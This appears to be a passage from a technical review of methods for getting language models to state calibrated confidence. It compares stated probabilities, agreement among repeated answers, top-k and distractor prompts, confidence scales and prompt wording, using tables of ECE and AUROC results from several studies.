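The case for stated confidence is weaker for Llama 2. Its written numbers had a lower ECE than agreement on all three sets of questions, but they ranked the answers worse on trivia (AUC 0.793 against 0.865) and science. They did better on both measures only on TruthfulQA. The verbal scale did fairly well for GPT-3.5. When its phrases were converted to numbers using the survey of human readers, its ECE on SciQ was 0.166, between the result for one guess and the result for two.

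### Considering the alternatives

The idea of asking for more guesses came from research on human judgement. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people to evaluate studies of capital punishment. People judged the evidence less one-sidedly if they first considered how they would have rated the same study with the opposite results. Telling them to be fair and unbiased helped much less. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer offered the explanation that someone who tests one answer mostly recalls facts that fit it, and that looking for reasons against the answer brings the other facts to mind.

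The analogy with a top-k prompt is loose, because the human technique depends on finding reasons and the prompt forbids any explanation. In the one-stage version, the model also writes its first probability before its second guess, so that number can't be a response to alternatives it has already written. The two-stage version is closer to the human procedure because it puts all the guesses before any of the probabilities. It cut GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ from 0.340 with one guess to 0.130 with four. The one-stage prompt got down to 0.065, so the drop doesn't depend on writing the alternatives first, though that may help.

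Xiong and colleagues suggest that awareness of several possible answers acts as a kind of normalisation, where the answers have to share a fixed amount of probability. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, a later paper by Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), shows how mechanical this sharing can be. They wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who won a certain award between two years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the rest of the question.

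| Llama-3.1-70B | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Stated confidence, top-k | 81.9% | 56.9% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 51.3% | 35.9% |

When questions had one correct answer, the top-k prompt lowered average confidence by 13 points but left it 34 points above the accuracy. When they had six, the model was right more often, but its top-k confidence fell by another 25 points, presumably because several of its guesses were correct and it divided the probability among them. That confidence, 56.9%, is close to the accuracy of 61.7% only by accident.

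Agreement has the same fault. Both methods assume that a question has one correct answer, but many everyday questions have several. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. If six replies out of twenty name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen, eighteen are right, yet acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.3. When the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama but by only 6 in the 8-billion one, possibly because the larger model could give more of the correct answers.

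### Asking the same question again

Xiong and colleagues began by simply asking GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B for an answer and a confidence. The eight sets of questions included school maths, dates, law and business ethics. All five models were heavily overconfident. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's stated confidence was not much better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

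They then compared four other prompts:

- **Chain of thought** asks the model to work through the problem step by step before it gives an answer and a confidence.
- **Self-probing** shows the question and the answer in a new chat and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. People often find it easier to spot mistakes in someone else's work.
- **Multi-step** asks for a confidence in each step of the reasoning and multiplies them, so five steps at 95% give 77%.
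- **Top-k** is the prompt from Tian and colleagues.

No prompt was best everywhere. Self-probing gave the steadiest gains for GPT-4, and top-k did best for GPT-3.5.

For agreement, the researchers collected five chain-of-thought replies to each question. The confidence in an answer Ỹ is the share of the M replies Ŷ_i that match it:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}]$$

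They got different replies by repeating the same question and relying on the model's own randomness, by rewording the question, or by adding a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be" followed by a random answer. The hints drew on people's tendency to stick to an answer they are sure of. Plain repetition ranked the answers best on average. The table gives its results for GPT-3.5, with ECE first and AUROC second.

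| Questions | Top-k, one reply | Chain of thought, one reply | Agreement of five replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.196 / 0.585 | 0.101 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.927 |
| Professional law | 0.167 / 0.589 | 0.397 / 0.522 | 0.260 / 0.656 |
| Dates | 0.261 / 0.742 | 0.234 / 0.574 | 0.170 / 0.668 |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 0.140 / 0.613 | 0.220 / 0.598 | 0.233 / 0.608 |
| Business ethics | 0.124 / 0.733 | 0.300 / 0.560 | 0.207 / 0.790 |

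Agreement among five replies ranked answers better than the confidence stated in a single chain-of-thought reply on all five tests, and had a lower ECE on four. The paper's conclusion in favour of agreement is based on this comparison. Nearly all of agreement's advantage over a single top-k reply comes from the maths test. Without that test, the average AUROC is 0.68 for agreement and 0.67 for top-k, while top-k has the lower ECE (0.17 against 0.22) and needs one reply instead of five.

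The top-k answers themselves were worse, though. GPT-3.5 solved 80% of the maths problems with chain of thought but only 23% with top-k, which leaves no room for working. The plain prompt doesn't ask for reasoning either, yet top-k was less accurate than the plain prompt on four of the five tests and tied with it on business ethics. On dates, accuracy fell from 47% with the plain prompt to 33% with top-k. So asking for several guesses may make the answers worse, while asking for one number appears not to.

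Xiong and colleagues also combined repeated answers with the model's own assessments. They ran the top-k prompt several times on GPT-4 and tried three ways of merging the replies on six tests. Counting agreement alone gave an average ECE of 0.120 and an average AUROC of 0.669. Weighting each reply by its stated confidence ranked answers better on five of the tests, but AUROC on school maths fell from 0.844 to 0.410, leaving the average at 0.669.

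The third method, Pair-Rank, ignores the stated probabilities and keeps only the order of the guesses. It looks for the set of probabilities P that best explains why one answer so often came before another, under the rule

$$\Pr(u \text{ before } v) = \frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}$$

If Canberra comes before Sydney in four replies out of five, Canberra should get about four times Sydney's probability. Pair-Rank reduced the average ECE to 0.069 but barely changed AUROC (0.676). As with the extra guesses in Tian's experiment, the overall level of confidence improved much more than its ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

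### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of score. Tian and colleagues based their main claim on ECE, where stated confidence clearly beat agreement. Their AUC figures for GPT-3.5 are nearly equal, at 0.879 against 0.869 on trivia and 0.744 against 0.752 on science. Agreement's most striking advantage in the other paper is in AUROC. So stated confidence may be closer to the model's actual accuracy, while agreement may be better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

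The questions differ too, and this probably matters more. Agreement is informative when wrong answers tend to differ from each other. A model solving a maths problem step by step can go wrong in many places, and two faulty solutions rarely end in the same number, so five matching results are good evidence that the answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers are identical, and agreement did no better there than one stated number. On a question that invites a misconception, the same wrong answer may be the most likely one every time. Tian and colleagues tested only factual recall and said that results might differ on reasoning-heavy questions.

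The papers also seem to contradict each other on chain of thought. Tian and colleagues found that it did not noticeably improve calibration in GPT-3.5, while Xiong and colleagues list it among the prompts that do. On GSM8K it reduced GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but mainly because accuracy rose from 28% to 80% while the model stayed about as confident as before. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. With chain of thought, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the problems and stated 100% confidence for every one, so its ECE was an excellent 0.064 but its confidence could not be used to find its mistakes. Written working helps little on trivia questions like those Tian and colleagues used, so accuracy did not rise to meet the model's confidence. Models trained to reason at length may behave differently, which is part of the question of when to ask.

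### Supplying the rivals

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine models on questions that listed the correct answer alongside three plausible wrong ones. A language model wrote the wrong answers, such as Lyon, Marseille and Bordeaux for the capital of France. Accuracy rose sharply, as it should when an open question becomes multiple choice. ECE mostly fell, though it rose for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on trivia. As with chain of thought, higher accuracy can lower ECE without any change in confidence. The experiment is informative about multiple-choice questions, but users can't apply the method to a question whose answer they don't know, because the options must include the correct answer.

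Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had the model produce the rivals itself and then rate each one separately. They argue that a model which knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim it reads. If it knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan, it may give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990. Both can't be right, and the excess over 100% is a warning. A top-k prompt hides that warning, because a model can make the numbers in a list add up to 1 by simple arithmetic without being any better informed. (It doesn't always manage even that. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), earlier work found that confidences listed together often add up to more than 1.)

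Their method, DINCO, uses the excess as a correction. If c_0 is the confidence in the main answer and c_j the confidence in the j-th rival, the corrected value is

$$\frac{c_0}{\max\bigl(1,\; c_0 + \sum_j w_j c_j\bigr)}$$

If two birth years each get 60%, the correction lowers each to 0.6/1.2, or 50%, and further plausible years would lower them more. The weight w_j shrinks when a rival answer repeats another rival or doesn't contradict the main answer. A small separate model judges whether either is the case. Without this step, the ECE of the corrected confidence on trivia rose from 0.171 to 0.358 for Qwen3-8B. The full method averages the corrected confidence with the agreement among five repeated answers.

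On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence across ten candidate answers was higher on average when its main answer was wrong, as the correction assumes. The correction alone raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853, and the full method reached 0.879 with an ECE of 0.097. Agreement alone did not match the full method, even with 100 samples. Unlike a top-k prompt, rating rival answers separately improved the ranking of the confidence scores as well as their level.

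This result used P(True), which is computed from token probabilities. Chat users have only the text, and with text alone the gain in ranking disappeared. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the text-only version was better calibrated for GPT-4.1 than agreement among ten answers (ECE of 0.161 versus 0.220) but ranked answers less well (AUROC of 0.605 versus 0.750). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern.

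The study also retested the top-k prompt, this time with ten guesses. Compared with P(True), the prompt had a lower ECE for three of the six models in the main results and a higher one for the other three. It ranked answers better for only one of the six. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE was 0.409 with P(True) and 0.535 with the top-k prompt. The comparison with P(True) doesn't isolate the effect of asking for more guesses, but it gives little reason to expect every newer model to show the large gains seen in 2023.

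### Repeated answers in newer models

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Each model answered 100 trivia questions and stated its confidence in the same reply. In a second call, it gave the probability that its answer was true. The paper calls this P(True), but the model wrote the number out, so it is a stated confidence obtained in two stages. The researchers then repeated each question in three further calls and measured agreement as the share of matching answers. They dropped one question with a disputed answer, which left 99.

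| Model and method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash, "P(True)" | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash, agreement | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stated with the answer | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, "P(True)" | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, agreement | 0.144 | 0.790 |

An AUROC above 0.9 from one stated number is far better than anything Xiong and colleagues saw with a plain request, though the questions here were easier. But DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so a different confidence on just one of Claude's errors could move its AUROC by up to 0.125. With so few errors, the gap between stating confidence with the answer and stating it afterwards is not meaningful, and it goes in opposite directions in the two models.

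The poor result for agreement is more informative because its cause is visible. All three repeats supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. A unanimous error can at best tie with a correct answer, so DeepSeek's AUROC could not have exceeded 0.78, and it reached 0.765. Three repeats also allow only four levels of confidence, and the script compared answers as text, so a correct answer in different words could count as disagreement. More repeats and a better comparison would probably help Claude's score more than DeepSeek's.

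Marking errors nearly spoiled the experiment. The script marked "Hazell" wrong because the reference answer was "James Hazell", and one reference answer was mistaken. Checking every supposed error by hand removed four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's. A correct answer marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence, and in a set with so few real errors it can dominate the result. In a side test, DeepSeek wrote 100 claims for short biographies, and Claude checked them against Wikipedia. Claude reported 20 contradictions, of which the researchers overturned 15. The claims in the remaining five had an average confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for supported claims.

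Models also repeat errors outside trivia. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without a written chain of reasoning, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. On one set of maths problems, the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. This weakens the explanation for why agreement worked in 2023, which assumed that wrong answers to maths problems would tend to differ from one another.

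With small models, agreement still gives the better Brier score. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared the methods on 842 factual and maths questions, using five Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. The models got 28% of the questions right. Agreement among ten answers had a Brier score of 0.147, against 0.171 for a five-phrase verbal scale converted to probabilities. Its ECE was worse, 0.068 against 0.033, because the verbal scale stayed close to the models' average accuracy. But agreement had twice the resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards giving different numbers to answers with different chances of being right. A likely reason this differs from Meyer's result is that a weak model's errors are often guesses, which vary from one answer to the next, while a strong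 model's few trivia errors are things it has learned wrongly. No experiment has tested this directly.

There is little evidence on very hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions, comparing agreement among ten sampled answers, average stated confidence and P(True). Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), while stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to skip, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

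Agreement among repeated answers is a poor measure of confidence in forecasts for another reason. A model that considers an event 70% likely may answer "yes" every time, so ten answers would put its confidence at 100%. In the forecasting tests of *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), using ten repeated answers gave lower accuracy than asking for a probability directly, and it improved calibration only in some cases. This was partly because ten answers can express probabilities only in steps of 10 percentage points.

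*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering three open-weight reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. The researchers sampled ten replies to each question and calculated the AUROC a user would get from fewer replies. For eight replies, "stated confidence" is the average confidence stated in the replies that gave the most common answer.

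| Method | Maths | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one reply | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight replies | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, two replies | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight replies | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two replies | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

On average, stated confidence did better than agreement for the same number of replies, the reverse of the 2023 result. But agreement was clearly ahead on competition maths and law, and with eight replies it was marginally ahead on physics and engineering. The averages for maths are unreliable because one of the three sets has only 60 problems.

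The combined score is the mean of agreement and stated confidence. With two replies, it beat either measure alone with eight, and the exact weights hardly mattered as long as both were included. The two measures overlapped least when there were few replies, so each could catch errors that the other missed. Meyer and colleagues tried the same average with their three repeats. It raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 and lowered Claude's from 0.937 to 0.926, but with so few errors they could not distinguish either result from no change. For reasoning models, where every extra reply requires another long chain of thought, Del and colleagues recommend stopping at two replies and averaging the two measures.

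## The scale and wording of the request

A prompt that asks a model how confident it is has to name a scale. Most researchers ask for a number from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1 and give the choice little thought. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models the same questions, using thirteen confidence scales. Some scales were finer than others, some started well above zero, and some had odd limits such as 0 to 73.

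The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. They answered 1,000 exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice versions of 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). A one-stage prompt asked for the answer and then a confidence rating, given as a whole number between the two limits. The bottom of the scale always meant "no confidence at all" and the top "absolute certainty", so only the numbers changed.

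### A few favourite numbers

On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the models had 101 values to choose from and used between 15 and 28 of them.

| Model | Most common number | Share of replies | Right when it gave that number | Right overall | Share of three most common numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% | 85.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% | 78.2% |
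| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% | 88.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% | 90.3% |

Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% of all questions. A user who saw "100" therefore learned almost nothing about whether that answer was more likely to be right. For each of the other five models, answers with the model's most common confidence number were only three or four percentage points more likely to be right than its answers overall.

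Between 89% and 97% of the stated confidence numbers were multiples of five. Giving most answers the same number does much more harm than rounding to the nearest five, which moves a number by at most 2.5 points.

Dai and Wang think that models favour round numbers because those numbers are common in their training text. As evidence, they report that just before Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B wrote the number, multiples of five held 92% and 94% of the probability, respectively. But a model picks its number from those probabilities, so this mostly shows again that the answers cluster on round numbers. It doesn't show whether the model had a more precise estimate that it didn't write down.

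The confidence values that models state do cluster around a few numbers. Xiong and colleagues saw this in 2023, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found it again in two models on four sets of questions. When Qwen3-32B judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, it used eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% in more than half of its replies.

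Some of Dai and Wang's other figures are harder to trust. They report that GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the school maths problems, although GPT-4 solved 93.6% of problems from the same collection in Xiong's experiment three years earlier. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong, which would make the models look more overconfident than they were.

Gemini's reported AUROC of 0.79 also can't be right if the table is correct. On the exam questions, Gemini stated a confidence of 100 for 66% of its answers, including about 62% of its wrong ones. No right answer can have a higher confidence than a wrong answer at 100, so the AUROC can be at most 0.58. The limits for the other two tests, calculated the same way, are 0.63 and 0.64. Qwen3-30B's figures have the same problem.

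### Finer and coarser scales

To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted each confidence number the model wrote to a position between 0 and 1. They subtracted the scale's lower limit and divided by the difference between its limits, so 15 on a scale of 0 to 20 becomes 0.75. They then scored the results with meta-d', a measure psychologists use to test how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

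The calculation needs a cutoff above which confidence counts as high. Let H be the share of right answers with high confidence and F the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Then

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance along the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If right and wrong answers get high confidence equally often, meta-d' is 0. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones get it, meta-d' is about 1.

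The efficiency ratio divides meta-d' by d', which in research on people measures how well they do the task itself. A ratio of 1 means a person's confidence uses all the information behind their answers, and a lower ratio means some of it is lost. This interpretation doesn't fit Dai and Wang's experiment well, because their formula for d' also uses stated confidence and correctness, with a different cutoff. The ratio therefore partly compares the confidence numbers with themselves, and it is safer to treat it as a rough index for comparing scales.

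| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 0–73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
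| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

All six models had their highest ratio on the 0–20 scale, as did Llama 3 8B, an older model added for this comparison. The advantage over the 0–100 scale was statistically significant for each model. It held for GPT-5.2 when the researchers reversed the labels at the ends of the scale or gave the model a persona. It also held for both GPT-5.2 and Maverick when they raised the temperature. Accuracy changed by less than one point across the scales from 0–5 to 0–100.

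The gain is real in these data but small. GPT-5.2's meta-d' rose from 1.84 to 1.92. A value of 1.84 could come from giving high confidence to 82% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, and 1.92 from 83% and 17%. The choice of model matters much more. On the usual scale, the ratio ranged from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2.

It is also unclear why 0 to 20 should be best. Its 21 values match the multiples of five from 0 to 100, so a model that would have written 95 can write 19 without losing precision. The models spread their replies more widely on the shorter scale. On the exam questions, the share of GPT-5.2's numbers that were multiples of five fell from 94% to 61%. If fewer round numbers were the whole explanation, 0 to 10 should have helped too, but its average ratio was 0.77, almost the same as the 0.76 for 0 to 100.

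The cutoff may account for some of the difference. Dai and Wang used cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.95 after conversion. With a cutoff of 0.9, high confidence means 91 or more on the usual scale of 0 to 100, 19 or 20 on the scale of 0 to 20, and only 10 on the scale of 0 to 10. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff and would have been a useful check, but they report it only for 0 to 100. Changing the scale is easy, so 0 to 20 is worth trying, though one experiment with these problems is weak evidence for a general rule.

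### Scales with odd limits

Raising the bottom of the scale to 20 made no significant difference, but raising it to 60 lowered the ratio for every model. On a scale from 60 to 100, a model should write 80 when it is halfway between no confidence and certainty, but the models' numbers clustered closer to the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's numbers covered 12.4% of the usual scale but only 7.2% of the 60-to-100 scale, or about three points.

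Here, too, the cutoff probably exaggerates the loss. A reply of 95 converts to 0.95 on the usual scale but to 0.875 on the scale from 60 to 100, so if a model kept writing 95 for its surest answers, those answers would fall below a cutoff of 0.9. The model would still be failing to use the scale as instructed, but its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

Dai and Wang tested a scale of 0 to 73 to see whether models would adapt to unfamiliar limits, and the models adapted only partly. Multiples of five made up 77% of GPT-5.2's numbers, compared with about 20% of the values on the scale. The scales 14–86 and 7–79 gave nearly the same results. On a scale of 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the replies fell clearly outside the limits, and Gemini's efficiency ratio dropped from 0.74 to 0.50. Even changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 lowered every model's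 ratio slightly.

### What clustering does to calibration scores

ECE depends on which answers share a bin, as the earlier example with 90% and 50% confidence showed. This is a bigger problem when most answers have one of two or three confidence values, because slightly moving a bin's edge can then put many of the answers in a different bin and change the ECE of the same model.

Dai and Wang found differences of this kind in their own results. GPT-5.2's ECE on the exam questions was 0.082 with ten bins and 0.102 with twenty. They also compared bins of equal width with bins that each hold the same number of answers:

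| Model and scale | ECE, bins of equal width | ECE, equal numbers of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

The shorter scale seems to improve calibration by about 0.03 for both models when the bins have equal width, but the improvement shrinks to 0.003 when each bin holds the same number of answers. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from the binning.

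Bins that hold equal numbers of answers don't fully solve the problem either. If a model gives the number 100 for 68% of its answers, those answers have to be spread over about seven of ten bins, and which answer lands in which bin is arbitrary. With fewer than thirty distinct numbers in use, it is simpler to skip the bins and compare each number with the accuracy of the answers that received it. The rarer numbers will have too few answers to judge, but this comparison at least makes that visible.

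Clustering also distorts rankings of confidence methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues looked at the accuracy–rejection curve, which shows how accuracy changes as a user rejects more of the least confident answers. If half the answers carry the number 95, the user can only keep or reject them as a block, which leaves a gap in the curve. Drawing a straight line across that gap credits the method with choices it doesn't offer, a problem that a stepped line avoids. Confidence based on agreement among repeated answers ranked best with one type of line and worst with the other. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the stepped line for all comparisons.

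### Recovering a finer number

The written number leaves out information that the model had when it wrote it. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "95", 0.3 to "90" and 0.1 to "80", it will usually write 95. It will also write 95 if it assigns 0.9 to "95" and 0.1 to "100". Merdjanovska and colleagues recover the difference by weighting the possible digits by their token probabilities. In its simplest form, the result is an average over the numbers v that the model could have written:

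$$\hat{c} = \frac{\sum_v v\,P(v)}{\sum_v P(v)}$$

This gives 92 in the first case and 95.5 in the second, so answers that would have tied can now be ranked. The method raised the area under the stepped accuracy–rejection curve by 2.3 points over the plain written number, the best result of the methods compared. It needs no extra replies from the model.

This calculation needs token probabilities, which many users can't get. If a model writes 95 as two tokens, the calculation also has to combine the probabilities of both digits. Chat users can get a finer scale only by asking more than once and averaging the replies.

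### Rephrasing the request

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much the number moves when the request changes but the answer stays the same. They used 11 models, including GPT-4o, and short factual questions from four collections. After the model had answered, they asked for its confidence in seven ways:

- as a probability from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100%, or from 0 to 10
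- with the word "confidence" or "certainty" in place of "probability"
- as one of thirteen phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain"
- as one of the same phrases in a lettered list

For each question i they took the standard deviation s_i of the resulting numbers, converted to a scale of 0 to 1, and averaged it over N questions. Their robustness score is

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

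Stated confidence scored 0.913, meaning that the number typically varied by about nine percentage points around its average as the wording changed. This is more variation than the score suggests, because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, which makes the worst possible score 0.5 rather than 0. Models put most of their numbers between 80 and 100, so nine points can make the difference between an answer that looks doubtful and one that looks safe. A high score doesn't prove that the stated confidence is good, because a model that always wrote 90% would score a perfect 1.

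Some of the variation comes from converting phrases to numbers. Xia and colleagues counted "Almost Certain" as 0.95, so a model that wrote 1.0 on the numeric scale and picked the top phrase on the verbal one would appear five percentage points less confident on the verbal scale. The published wording of the "certainty" request asks for a number from 0 to 10, although its label indicates a scale of 0 to 1. If the researchers sent it in that form, they changed both the wording and the scale.

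Rewording the instruction to answer the question, while keeping the confidence request the same, gave a score of 0.986, or about 1.4 points of variation. Some cases were much more extreme than this average. A 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same answer to a question about the chemical element with the symbol Ti under ten versions of the instruction, such as "give ONLY the answer" and "answer the question with minimal words", but it stated a confidence of 1.00 after five of them and 0.00 after the other five.

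Two requests that differ only slightly give similar results. In *Look It Up* (2026), Kale asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 factual questions. One prompt told the model to rate its confidence in the answer, and the other told it to give a confidence score with its answer. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude, and the correlations were almost as high when the models could search the web.

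These correlations would have been just as high if the second prompt had taken twenty points off every answer, so they don't show that the level stayed the same. Kale also didn't send the same prompt twice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from the wording and how much from ordinary variation between replies.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, checked the level of confidence as well, using five small open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One request asked for a decimal between 0.0 and 1.0 and gave 0.8 as an example. The other asked "How confident are you in your answer?" and gave 75% as an example. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options, the first request produced confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Every model was still heavily overconfident with the second request, and for four of the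 five the gap changed by less than ten points. So a model can stay overconfident when the wording changes, even though the exact figure shifts. The examples in the two prompts may also have affected the numbers, as sample scores did in the trials by Zhang and colleagues.

### Words or numbers

A phrase such as "highly likely" is easy to read and doesn't suggest a precision that the model lacks. In the 2023 tests, phrases did about as well as plain percentages for GPT-3.5. Xia and colleagues found that responses to the phrase requests agreed less well with responses to the other requests than those responses did with each other. Models of up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble, especially with the lettered list.

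Phrases also give models few levels in the range they mostly use. Of the thirteen phrases, six stand for chances below 50%, which models rarely state. Only three stand for 80% or more, while a model writing multiples of five has five numbers in that range. In two pairs of phrases, one of them "Likely" and "Probably", both phrases convert to the same number. Dai and Wang's coarsest scale, 0 to 5, gave every model a lower meta-d' than the other four scales that start at zero, which suggests that having so few levels loses information. However, they did not test phrases, and Xia and colleagues did not publish separate calibration scores for their seven requests.

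Numbers are better for software that sorts or averages answers, because they need no conversion table. Words lose some detail, but that matters less to a person reading a single answer. If the model would have written 95 most of the time anyway, "highly likely" conveys about as much.

### Telling the model to be cautious

A prompt can also include an instruction to be more or less confident. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses five versions of a request for an answer and a percentage confidence, one of them neutral. The table shows how much each of the other four changed GPT-3.5's average confidence from the neutral version, over seven sets of questions.

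| Version | What it adds to the neutral request | Change in average confidence, points |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | Avoid high confidence in wrong answers, and give almost all answers low confidence | −26.0 to −14.7 |
| Cautious | Avoid high confidence in wrong answers | −1.6 to 0.0 |
| Confident | Avoid low confidence in right answers | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Very confident | Avoid low confidence in right answers, and give almost all answers high confidence | −0.7 to +5.4 |

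The milder versions had almost no effect, and the "confident" one slightly lowered confidence on all seven sets. GPT-3.5 seems to have responded only to the plain order to write low or high numbers, not to the advice about which mistakes to avoid. The order to write high numbers had less effect than the order to write low ones, probably because the numbers were already close to the top of the scale.

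Telling GPT-3.5 to be very cautious and write low numbers did more than lower its stated confidence. On a task that involved counting objects, its confidence under a neutral prompt was useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.503. The very cautious prompt spread the numbers out, and about 90% of the answers given at 100% confidence were then right, compared with about 10% of those given at 10%. That is a striking result for one sentence of instructions, but the researchers chose it as their opening example, so it may not be typical.

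Their full method, SteerConf, sends all five prompts and combines the replies. If μ is the average of the five confidences, σ their standard deviation and κ the share of replies that give the most common answer, the combined confidence is

$$c = \mu \times \kappa \times \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

Suppose the five prompts yield 60, 90, 90, 90 and 95%, and four of the five answers match. The average is 85%, the agreement is 0.8 and the last factor is about 0.87, and multiplying the three gives a combined confidence of 59%. Neither the agreement nor the last factor can exceed 1, so the combined confidence is never higher than the average.

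That is useful if a model is badly overconfident and harmful if it is not. Without step-by-step reasoning, SteerConf cut GPT-3.5's average ECE from 0.418 to 0.207. For Llama 3 70B, it reduced ECE on school maths from 0.748 to 0.452 but raised it on business ethics from 0.150 to 0.265.

Much of SteerConf's benefit also comes from asking five times. Xiong and colleagues had already found that agreement among five replies to one unchanged prompt ranks answers better than a single reply does. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 had an average AUROC of 0.730 on five tests using this agreement method and 0.754 using SteerConf. The difference was larger for Llama 3, which scored 0.652 with agreement and 0.745 with SteerConf. Applying SteerConf's formula to five replies to the neutral prompt would have shown how much the cautious and confident wording adds, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this.

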